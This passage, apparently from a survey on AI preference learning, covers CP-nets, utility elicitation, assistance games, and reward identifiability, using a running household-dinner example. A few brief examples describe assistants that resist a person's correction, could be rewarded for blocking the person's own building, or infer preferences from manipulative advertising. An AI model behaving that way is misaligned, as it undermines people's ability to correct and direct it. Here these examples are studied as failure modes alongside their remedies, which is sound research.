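CP-nets give no amounts, so they often can't settle how much heat the resident would give up for a shorter wait. A generalised additive utility can. It divides the features into groups, which may overlap, gives each combination of values within a group a number, and adds up the numbers:

u(dinner) = u₁(features in group 1) + … + uₘ(features in group m).

Suppose heat and spice form one group, with values of 4 for hot and spicy, 2 for hot and mild, 0 for cold and mild, and −2 for cold and spicy. Meat and cooking time are each in their own group. The value of spice can then depend on heat but not on meat. How much the model rules out depends on the grouping, and if all the features are in one group, it rules out nothing. Twenty yes/no features describe 1,048,576 outcomes, but if the features fall into ten separate pairs, 40 numbers are enough to give the value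 of every outcome.

An additive utility puts every feature in its own group. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses lotteries to state exactly when preferences can be represented this way. Consider a coin toss between a hot spicy dinner and a cold mild one, and another between a hot mild dinner and a cold spicy one. Both give a 50% chance of a hot dinner and a 50% chance of a spicy one, so a resident with an additive utility must be indifferent between them. With the numbers above, the first toss is worth 2 on average and the second 0, so no additive utility fits.

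Overlapping groups make questions harder to phrase. If spice shares one group with heat and another with meat, the assistant could add 1 to every spicy entry in the first group and subtract 1 from every spicy entry in the second without changing any dinner's total. It therefore makes no sense to ask what "hot and spicy" is worth within its group. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by holding fixed the features that share a group with those in the question. For example, the assistant specifies a dinner without meat and asks whether the resident would rather have it hot and mild for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of hot and spicy and a 40% chance of cold and spicy. With the numbers above, the resident takes the certain dinner, and would do so until the chance of the better outcome reached two thirds. The question needn't mention cooking time. Leaving out such features matters when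 the list is long, because people struggle to weigh more than five or six at once.

Such local questions provide most of the information the assistant needs, but they can't show how much one group matters compared with another. For that, the assistant needs the utilities of two complete dinners per group, the best and worst it can make by changing only that group. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas, 2012) extends local questions to learners that keep probabilities over utilities and look one question ahead.

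The assistant can also act before it knows every number. Braziunas and Boutilier use minimax regret, choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the curry's utility lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the stew's between 0.6 and 0.7, the curry could be at most 0.2 worse than the stew, and the stew at most 0.3 worse than the curry. The assistant therefore serves curry, or asks more questions if 0.2 is too much to risk.

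### From additive utilities to robot rewards

The linear reward functions common in robotics are additive utilities in a simple form. For a yes/no feature, only the difference between its two values affects a comparison. Call this difference the weight w, and let x be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Then

u = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and the constant cancels when the person compares two options. For a measured feature, such as a robot arm's distance from a person, multiplying by a weight adds another assumption, that every extra centimetre counts equally. Someone who wants the arm at a middle distance fits an additive utility but not this linear one, unless the designer also lists the square of the distance as a feature.

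The same trick can handle dependence. If the designer adds "hot and spicy" to the list, weights of 2 for heat, −2 for spice and 4 for the combination reproduce the four numbers above. A linear reward function can therefore describe any preference over dinners if someone has listed the right combinations.

### Strict priorities

In a lexicographic order, the resident compares two dinners on the most important feature and considers the next only to break a tie. This is a special case of an additive utility in which each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. Four questions, one for each feature, are enough to learn which values the resident prefers. At most five more rank the features by importance, for example by asking whether the resident would take a hot mild dinner over a cold spicy one. Nine questions are therefore enough to rank all 16 dinners.

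| Assumption | A preference it allows | A preference it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CP-net without cycles | Spice only in hot food | Hot food if spicy and cold if mild, together with spice only in hot food |
| Generalised additive utility, with only heat and spice grouped | Spice adds 2 to a hot dinner and subtracts 2 from a cold one | Spice is worth more in dinners with meat |
| Additive utility | Spice makes up for a cold dinner | Spice only in hot food |
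| Lexicographic order | Any hot dinner beats any cold one | Heat comes first, but enough other good features make up for a cold dinner |

Stronger assumptions leave fewer possible rankings of the 16 dinners, which lowers the minimum number of questions. If the preferred option for each feature doesn't depend on the other features, about 27 million rankings remain, so finding the full ranking takes at least 25 questions. Assuming an additive utility leaves 5,376 rankings and a minimum of 13 questions. Assuming a lexicographic order leaves 384 rankings and a minimum of nine questions, and nine are enough.

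### Finding out what depends on what

So far, the assistant has known which features have parents. In practice it must usually find out, and theorists distinguish two kinds of query for this. In a membership query, the assistant asks for a pairwise comparison, meaning whether the person prefers one given option to another. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete model and asks whether the model is right. If it isn't, the person gives a pair of options that the model gets wrong.

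Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, prove that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn CP-nets efficiently. Suppose 15 features describe a dinner, and the resident wants wine only if four particular features are all present. There are 1,365 possible sets of four. The assistant proposes one, and the resident replies that they wouldn't want wine with a dinner that has exactly those four features. The reply is true, but it rules out only the proposed set, so with unlucky replies the assistant could make 1,364 wrong proposals. If ten features out of 1,023 matter, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets.

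Adding membership queries solves the problem, because the learner can then run its own experiments. In one of Koriche and Zanuttini's examples, a household robot picks evening outfits for its owner, Susan. One evening she swaps the white shirt it chose for a red one, and on another she swaps a red shirt for a white one. To find out why, the robot describes an outfit that matches the first evening's in half of the features and the second's in the rest, and asks which shirt she would wear with it. Her answer shows which half contains the feature that explains her choice. Each such question halves the number of candidates, and in the example two questions are enough to show that her preference depends on the colour of her trousers.

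The number of equivalence queries is at most one more than the total number of rows and arrows in the person's CP-net. With n features, the number of membership queries is at most the number of arrows times log₂ n, rounded up. Susan prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and wants a red shirt if the two match and a white one if they don't. Her CP-net has six rows and two arrows. If the robot's list has six features, the robot needs at most nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. If the list had 1,000 features and the other 997 didn't matter to her, the robot would still need at most nine equivalence queries, and at most 20 membership queries.

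Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) object in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* that people can't check a complete model of their own preferences. The only real equivalence queries they know of are answered by programs. Susan does supply counterexamples without inspecting the robot's model, by changing her shirt. But if she stops changing outfits, the robot has learned only that its model works for the outfits it has offered.

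### Comparisons alone

Alanazi and colleagues therefore study membership queries by themselves, using only pairs that differ in one feature. Their simplest algorithm assumes that each feature has at most one parent. To learn about spice, the assistant asks whether the resident prefers it in a quick, cold dinner without meat, then in a slow, hot dinner with meat. Every possible parent has changed, so if the answers agree, spice has no parent. If they differ, the assistant finds the parent by halving, as Susan's robot did. For n yes/no features and e arrows, this takes at most about 2n + e log₂ n questions. The four dinner features take eight questions, plus up to two more to trace spice to heat. Knowing the arrow in advance would have reduced the total from ten to five.

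For 20 features, the algorithm needs at most 135 questions. Alanazi and colleagues also prove that no method using these comparisons can guarantee success with fewer than 40. The number can't be logarithmic, as it was with equivalence queries, because any feature the assistant hasn't asked about might matter.

This algorithm is reliable only if each feature has at most one parent, meaning that the preference for it depends on at most one other feature. Suppose Susan's choice of shirt depends on both her jacket and her trousers. If both change from black to white, they still match, so she still wants a red shirt, and the algorithm wrongly concludes that neither matters. When features may have up to k parents, a second algorithm tests each feature under enough settings of the other features to include every combination of values for any k of them. With four features and up to two parents each,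 four settings per feature are enough. The number of settings grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ, so the method is practical only if each preference depends on a few features.

Choosing the questions also makes the computation easier. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) prove in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* that learning a CP-net from comparisons someone else has picked is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. They give an algorithm that works if the comparisons meet certain conditions. One-feature comparisons are easy to process because each corresponds to a row of a table.

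### How flexible a model is

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers agrees with some model in the class. If that set has d questions, all 2ᵈ patterns of answers are possible, so the answers to some of the questions never determine the answers to the rest.

For CP-nets, counting rows gives a lower bound on the VC dimension. In a network without cycles that has 20 yes/no features, each with at most one parent, at least one feature has no parent and so has one row. The other 19 can have two rows each, which makes 39 rows in total. The assistant can write one question for each row, and the resident could answer each either way, so the VC dimension is at least 39. If there is no limit on parents, the second feature can depend on the first, the third on the first two, and so on, which gives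 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 rows.

Alanazi and colleagues prove that this second figure, which would be 15 for the 16 dinners, is exact. If each dinner is drawn as a point and each question as a line joining the two dinners it compares, any 16 questions form at least one loop. Under some pattern of answers, each dinner in the loop is preferred to the next, and the last to the first. No ranking allows that, so for any set of 16 questions, at least one pattern of answers is impossible.

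In the worst case, any method that uses membership and equivalence queries needs at least 0.415 times the VC dimension, which is 17 queries for the first class and about 435,000 for the second. With randomly chosen examples, the number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension. Koriche and Zanuttini used a lower bound on the VC dimension to show that their algorithm was close to the best possible. Alanazi and colleagues found that the bound was wrong unless the number of parents was much smaller than the number of features, but the algorithm is still close to the minimum in a corrected comparison.

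### Wrong and missing answers

Alanazi and colleagues also consider a person who answers "I don't know" to some questions and another who answers some wrongly. Repeating a question gets the same reply, so the assistant instead asks about the same feature in settings that each differ in one other feature, and takes a majority vote. If the person's preference about spice depends only on heat, changing the meat or the cooking time shouldn't change the answer.

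With 20 features and at most one parent each, every question has 19 neighbours, and at most one of them has a different true answer. The method works if the resident leaves no more than 16 of the 19 unanswered, or answers no more than seven wrongly. These limits must hold for every question's neighbours, so the errors have to be spread out. Four dinner features are too few for the guarantee. If any answer might be wrong, the method also needs many more questions, because the assistant replaces each of up to 135 questions with 19, or up to 2,565 in total. If answers are only missing, it needs the extra questions only where the resident had no answer.

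If a feature can depend on all the others, some rows of its table apply to only one pair of options, so a single missing answer can make it impossible to learn the CP-net exactly. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents an algorithm that allows for inconsistent answers as it searches for which features each one depends on, and reports tests on artificial and real data.

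### When a feature is missing from the list

These guarantees assume that every feature that matters is on the list. Suppose the resident values spice at 2 and garlic at −3, but garlic isn't on the list. If every spicy dinner in this kitchen contains garlic, the assistant learns that spice is worth −1. That predicts the resident's choices well until a new cook leaves out the garlic. The assistant then avoids the spicy dinners, which the resident would now enjoy most.

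If only half of the spicy dinners contain garlic, the answers look noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the resident chooses the spicy dinner over an otherwise identical mild one 88% of the time without garlic and 27% of the time with it, or 57% overall. An assistant that fits one weight to these answers estimates the value of spice at about 0.3, as if the resident hardly cared about it. More answers would make the assistant more confident in this estimate without correcting it. In a CP-net, garlic would be a missing parent of spice, and a majority vote would treat some of the resident's correct answers as errors.

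One precaution is to start with a long list of features. Under Koriche and Zanuttini's bound, going from 1,000 features to 2,000 adds only one membership query per arrow if the person also corrects the learner's mistakes. With comparisons alone, each extra feature requires at least two more questions, so the same change adds at least 2,000.

The assistant can also look for signs that its list of features is incomplete. If the resident clearly prefers one of two dinners that are identical on every listed feature, some unlisted difference must explain the preference. The assistant can then ask what made that dinner better. This is a feature query, a question that asks a person to name a property that matters to them.

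Once the resident has named a feature, the assistant has to learn what it means. Alanazi and colleagues cite earlier work by Boutilier and others that treats this as a separate learning task and solves it with membership queries, which here ask whether an item has the feature. Suppose the resident asks for "winter food", meaning anything hot and slow-cooked. The assistant starts with a hot, slow-cooked, spicy dinner with meat that the resident agrees is winter food, then changes one feature at a time and asks whether it still counts. The resident says no when the dinner is cold or quickly cooked, but yes when it is mild or meatless. If the assistant knows that the definition is a list of required features, these four questions are enough to identify those features. These four features can't define "without garlic", because dinners with and without garlic can have the same four features. For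 that, the assistant needs new information about the food, such as the cook's list of ingredients.

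## What is proved about learning while acting for a person

So far, the assistant has asked all its questions before cooking. In practice it has to serve something every evening, even if it has more to learn, and it can learn from the resident's reaction to the food as well as from answers. It therefore has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the resident.

### When asking pays

Suppose the assistant must choose between a spicy dinner and a mild one. The right dinner is worth 10 to the resident and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If the assistant's confidence in its best guess is p, acting on the guess is worth 10p on average. Asking first always leads to the right dinner, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The assistant should therefore ask whenever p is below 90%.

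Each later row of the table changes one detail of this example.

| Circumstances | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 90% |
| The resident's answer is right only 88% of the time | 78% |
| One answer settles ten dinners, and the assistant gets no other feedback | 99% |
| A wrong dinner does harm worth −100 | 99.1% |
| The resident can swap a wrong dinner for the right one, at a cost of 2 | 50% |

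In the last row, a wrong dinner is still worth 8 after the swap. With two options, guessing is then worth at least 9 on average, even when both are equally likely, so asking is never better than guessing.

The assistant can't decide whether to ask from information gain alone. If the kitchen has run out of chilli, the question about spice still yields 0.40 bits, but the answer can't change tonight's dinner. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the outcome the value of information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two measures in language-model assistants that handled ambiguous questions from simulated users. With one model, the versions that tried to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the version that used the value of information, and the final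 answers were about equally good.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning while acting for a person as a game between the person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. The reward at each step depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ, which stands for the person's preferences. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior over the possible values of θ.

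The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts as if no machine were watching. In an assistance game, the person can also act to teach the machine.

Because the assistant receives the person's reward, it has a reason to ask questions without being told to be curious, and a reason to defer. Suppose a new dish has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Serving it is worth 2 on average, and dropping the idea is worth 0. Announcing the dish and letting the resident veto it is worth 6 on average if the resident always judges correctly, because only a bad dish is blocked. If the resident judges correctly with probability q, deferring is worth 10q − 4. This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6, which is how often the assistant would be right if it simply guessed that the dish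 was good. An assistant that is already certain about the dish gains nothing by deferring.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a person has a reason to teach a robot their preferences. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person's most valuable pair is two staples, worth 1.02. But from that choice the robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

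Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a decision problem for a single actor, where only θ is hidden. The machine needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history. The reduction makes the problem exponentially easier than cooperative games with hidden information in general, though still hard. The result assumes that the person knows θ, that θ never changes, and that the person and the machine share a prior and can agree on their strategies beforehand. They acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy.

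Sharing a reward with a robot doesn't guarantee that a person can correct it. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, so it expects them to place a block at the side with certainty if they want A and with probability 0.5 if they want B. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises only to 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B. The person can't stop this robot from building B whenever its initial probability for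 A is below one third.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves with the robot's interpretation in mind. Someone who wanted B would have placed a block on top, because that rules out A, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible strategy in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. The robot then learns the goal from one move, whatever prior it started with. The proof covers the limiting case of a perfectly rational person who shares the robot's convention about what each move means.

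### Learning from surprises

The resident may prefer to speak up only when something goes wrong. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves a limit on how often things can go wrong. The learner faces a series of tasks, each with its own known reward, such as a reward for parallel parking a car. The person adds unstated preferences that are the same in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. In each task the learner proposes a way of acting. If the proposal falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

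Suppose d weights describe the unstated preferences, each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the features are scaled so that their sizes add up to at most 1 for any way of acting. The number of surprises is then at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

however many tasks there are and whoever chooses them. With four features and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 175. With a tolerance of 0.01, it is 267.

The proof tracks an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the weights the learner still considers possible. The learner acts as if the weights at its centre were correct. Suppose it serves stew and the resident demonstrates curry. Stew scores at least as high as curry under the central weights, but lower under the true ones. A plane through the centre therefore separates the true weights from half of the ellipsoid, so the learner can discard that half and draw the smallest ellipsoid around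 the rest. Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least 9.5% when there are four features. But weights very close to the true ones never lead to a shortfall greater than ε, so the learner never discards them. The ellipsoid can't become smaller than the region containing those weights, which limits how many surprises can occur.

If an adversary picks the tasks, every learner's expected number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), so the upper bound may be too high by a factor of about d.

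A learner that picks its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations, a number proportional to log(1/ε) regardless of the number of weights. Amin and colleagues construct a task in which the person can start in any of many states and either stay there or leave for a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state. The person's choice then shows whether the state's unknown value is above or below a number the learner has chosen, and one demonstration shows this for every state. Each new task halves the range of possible values for every state, so seven demonstrations determine every value to within 0.01. However, a full demonstration for 1,000 states contains 999 separate choices, so the person makes nearly 7,000 choices in total.

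The person must notice every shortfall greater than ε and demonstrate the best behaviour. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable if a soup is slightly bland, but not if the person gets ill from fish they didn't notice was spoiled. They also prove a bound for people who demonstrate only a single run from the point where the learner went wrong, but it is larger by a factor of about 1/ε².

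### When one mistake is too many

A limit of 175 surprises is too weak a guarantee if any of them could put the resident in hospital. Suppose the resident is allergic to exactly one of 16 ingredients, and the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant could serve a dish if it contains at most half of the remaining suspect ingredients. Each allergic reaction then rules out at least half of the suspects, so the resident has at most four reactions. A more cautious assistant serves a dish only if it contains no suspects, and otherwise asks whether the dish is safe. It never causes a reaction but may need 15 questions, because each answer might clear only one ingredient.

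The cautious strategy is an example of "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set a related goal, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect cases that its training data leave open and refer them to a person. In the allergy example, the guarantee holds only if the answers are truthful and the list includes the actual cause.

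Asking is essential when a learner can't undo its actions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world in which one action earns 1 at every step and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. A second world is identical except that the actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both.

In Kosoy's solution, the learner can delegate a decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. The learner keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the world and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, which makes the action safe; otherwise it delegates.

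For a learner that plans about H steps ahead, the total loss compared with the best policy grows at most like H^(3/4), and the number of delegations very probably grows no faster than H^(1/4). Planning 16 times as far ahead multiplies the bound on loss by 8 and the bound on delegations by 2, so the bounds on loss per step and on the share of delegated steps both fall. The learner can end up performing much better than an advisor who usually chooses safe but mediocre actions. The proof requires a finite number of states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

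*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. The learner can ask a mentor what to do and tries to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor does. The paper first proves that this is impossible in general. The mentor's correct action might switch back and forth across many narrow ranges of situations. A learner that asks about a shrinking share of cases never asks about most of those ranges and has to guess. Each wrong guess may add only a little risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain.

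The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited flexibility, measured by the VC dimension or a stricter alternative. If the VC dimension is used, the situations also mustn't be too concentrated in a few places. The second assumption, called local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor would take action a in situation x′, then taking a in situation x, instead of what the mentor would do in x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is the same constant everywhere. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the two cases are described in a way that places them far apart.

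The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action from occasional questions. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. The predictions limit the number of mistakes, and the extra questions limit the harm of each. Suppose one number describes each situation and there are a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most 1%. With four numbers per situation, the same formulas give 460,000 questions and an added risk of 22%, so the guarantee is weak when situations take many numbers to describe, unless the number of rounds is enormous.

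*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward. As the learning period grows, the learner's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of questions both approach zero. The shortfall is measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that falls into a trap can't count as successful just because it does as well as possible from there.

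In both results, the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers whenever asked. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the learner's guaranteed performance is only as good as the mentor's. Unlike Kosoy's, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner will ever do better than the mentor.

### Solving assistance games at scale

Early assistance games had only about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house out of blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose a point for each incorrect one.

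PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing because most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own changes helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could reward an assistant for stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. Working with a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%.

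The advantage also held with real players. Each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert, in random order after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero learned by watching and from corrections, without asking questions in words. For example, when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed others.

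These results do not prove that AssistanceZero found the best strategy. It learns a good response to one fixed model of the person, so errors in that model can carry over into its behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. Those that assumed people simply maximise reward predicted real players badly and built much faster than the players did. The chosen model combined planning with imitation of recorded play from five people.

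Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply assistance games to requests in ordinary language. In their method, REVOIR, a language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how much they would improve the final action. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for asking, and otherwise acts immediately.

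REVOIR was tested on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. For new users, it satisfied 49.5% of preferences without background knowledge and 56.0% when the prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In the separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, as the last row of the table above would suggest. The other methods in that comparison asked more.

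These tests used only simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with a second. For example, if a dish is safe only when it contains neither nuts nor shellfish, learning that it has no nuts may not justify serving it, but learning that it has neither would.

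## What answers alone cannot reveal

Every guarantee so far has assumed some link between what people prefer and what they say or do, such as that a person always picks the better option, usually does, or at least never walks into a trap. Implications and known orderings only reduce the number of questions needed, but without an assumption like this the assistant can't learn anything from an answer.

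### Opposite tastes, identical choices

Suppose the resident can have curry or salad each evening and always takes curry. They probably prefer curry, but a resident who preferred salad and reliably picked the option they liked less would make the same choices, and so would one who takes curry out of habit.

| How the resident chooses | Utility of curry | Utility of salad | What the assistant should serve |
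|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better option | 1 | 0 | Curry |
| Always picks the worse option | 0 | 1 | Salad |
| Takes curry whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | Either |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can fit it if paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly those actions. The three explanations in the table also predict the same future choices, so watching for longer doesn't help. Asking doesn't help either, because an answer is one more action, and someone who always picks the worse dinner may also always name the worse one when asked which they prefer.

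An assistant with no assumptions about the planner can't protect itself by being cautious. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. With two dinners to choose between, tossing a coin keeps the worst-case loss at exactly half.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be turned into a program for the behaviour by adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is almost as simple as the behaviour, since it adds only a reward of zero for everything. In the perverse explanation, the reward function has the opposite sign from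 the true one and the planner reverses it back, which takes only a few more instructions than the true explanation.

The true explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. They assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take few instructions.

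The resident's behaviour gives no reason to reject the perverse explanation, though hardly anyone would believe it. Milder versions of the problem are common. If the resident buys salad every week but eats crisps every night, they may prefer crisps, or they may prefer salad but lack willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting purchases that people really like the products.

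### Choosing more revealing situations

A learner can resolve some ambiguity by changing the situation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y a little. The learner can test this by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then it values y too, and the learner can begin to compare how much it values each square.

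If the learner can design any environment, a few experiments are enough. For the 16 dinners, it would first find the resident's favourite and least favourite through direct choices. It would then have the resident choose between each remaining dinner and gambles on those two, repeatedly halving the range of possible values to place the dinner on a scale from 0 to 1, as in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The scale's zero point and unit remain arbitrary, but they don't affect any choice.

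The proof assumes the agent always acts optimally. If the resident always picks the worse option, the same experiments produce an equally precise but upside-down scale, with the least favourite dinner at 1 and the favourite at 0. Better experiments can distinguish between reward functions once the planner is known, but they can't identify the planner.

### Which reward functions fit the same data

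Even with the right model of the person, some kinds of data leave several reward functions possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of data as a function f, where f(R) is what a learner would see with unlimited data if the true reward function were R. The learner can't tell R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The learner will use the reward function to compute something, g(R), such as the best plan. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

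Suppose curry is worth 3 to the resident and salad 0, and stew is worth either 1 or 2. If the resident never makes a mistake, comparisons between the dishes reveal only their order, which is the same in both cases. The order is enough to choose the best dinner, but not to choose between stew and a difficult recipe that produces curry half the time and leaves the resident with salad the other half. The recipe is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than stew if stew is worth 1 and worse if stew is worth 2.

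Mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the resident picks stew over salad 73% of the time if stew is worth 1 more than salad, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for behaviour over many steps. People who choose better actions more often, but not always, reveal more about their reward function than people who act perfectly, as long as the learner knows the form of the noise.

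Two ambiguities remain when such a learner only watches behaviour. The first is when a reward arrives. A reward function could give 4 points for having the ingredients and deduct those points at the next step, whether the assistant cooks the food or lets it rot. With an adjustment for delay, every plan's total reward stays the same, so the best plan does not change.

The other concerns chance, and it can do harm. Suppose deliveries arrive hot half the time, and the resident's rate of ordering implies that they value a delivery at 1 on average. A hot delivery might be worth 2 and a cold one 0, or the reverse. Both possibilities predict the same orders as long as the odds stay the same, but they imply opposite advice about a new courier whose food is always hot. Asking the resident to compare an evening with a hot delivery to one with a cold delivery shows which is right. In this respect, comparisons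 between complete courses of events reveal more than watching what someone chooses.

### When the model of the person is wrong

These results assume that the learner's model of the person is correct, which is never quite true in practice. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that every method of learning rewards relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology that will inevitably be partly wrong, so people should trust only methods that tolerate moderate errors in those assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions.

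Some errors do little damage. Suppose the resident answers less consistently than the assistant assumes. When one dinner's utility is higher by 2, the assistant expects the resident to pick it 88% of the time, but the resident picks it only 73% of the time, so the assistant estimates the difference at 1. If it halves every difference this way, it still ranks the dinners correctly, but it will underestimate the value of a question when deciding whether to interrupt the resident.

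An error about which options were available can be much worse. Suppose the kitchen has run out of chilli, so the resident takes the mild soup. An assistant that doesn't know this lowers its probability that the resident likes spice from 0.7 to 0.24, and to less than 0.01 after three such evenings. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues that found such errors can be catastrophic.

Methods can also be wrong about how people discount the future. Most assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the first days of delay matter most, describes people better. Suppose the resident divides the value of a meal by one plus the number of days until it arrives. The resident prefers a takeaway worth 5 tonight to a roast worth 8 tomorrow, because the roast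 counts for only 4. If both are a week further away, the takeaway counts for 0.63 and the roast for 0.89, so the resident plans to have the roast. No exponential discount rate fits both choices, because an exponential discounter would choose the takeaway tonight only if a day's delay left less than 62.5% of a meal's value, and the roast next week only if it left more.

Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people who discount future rewards non-exponentially generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them, even when the correct discounting formula is known.

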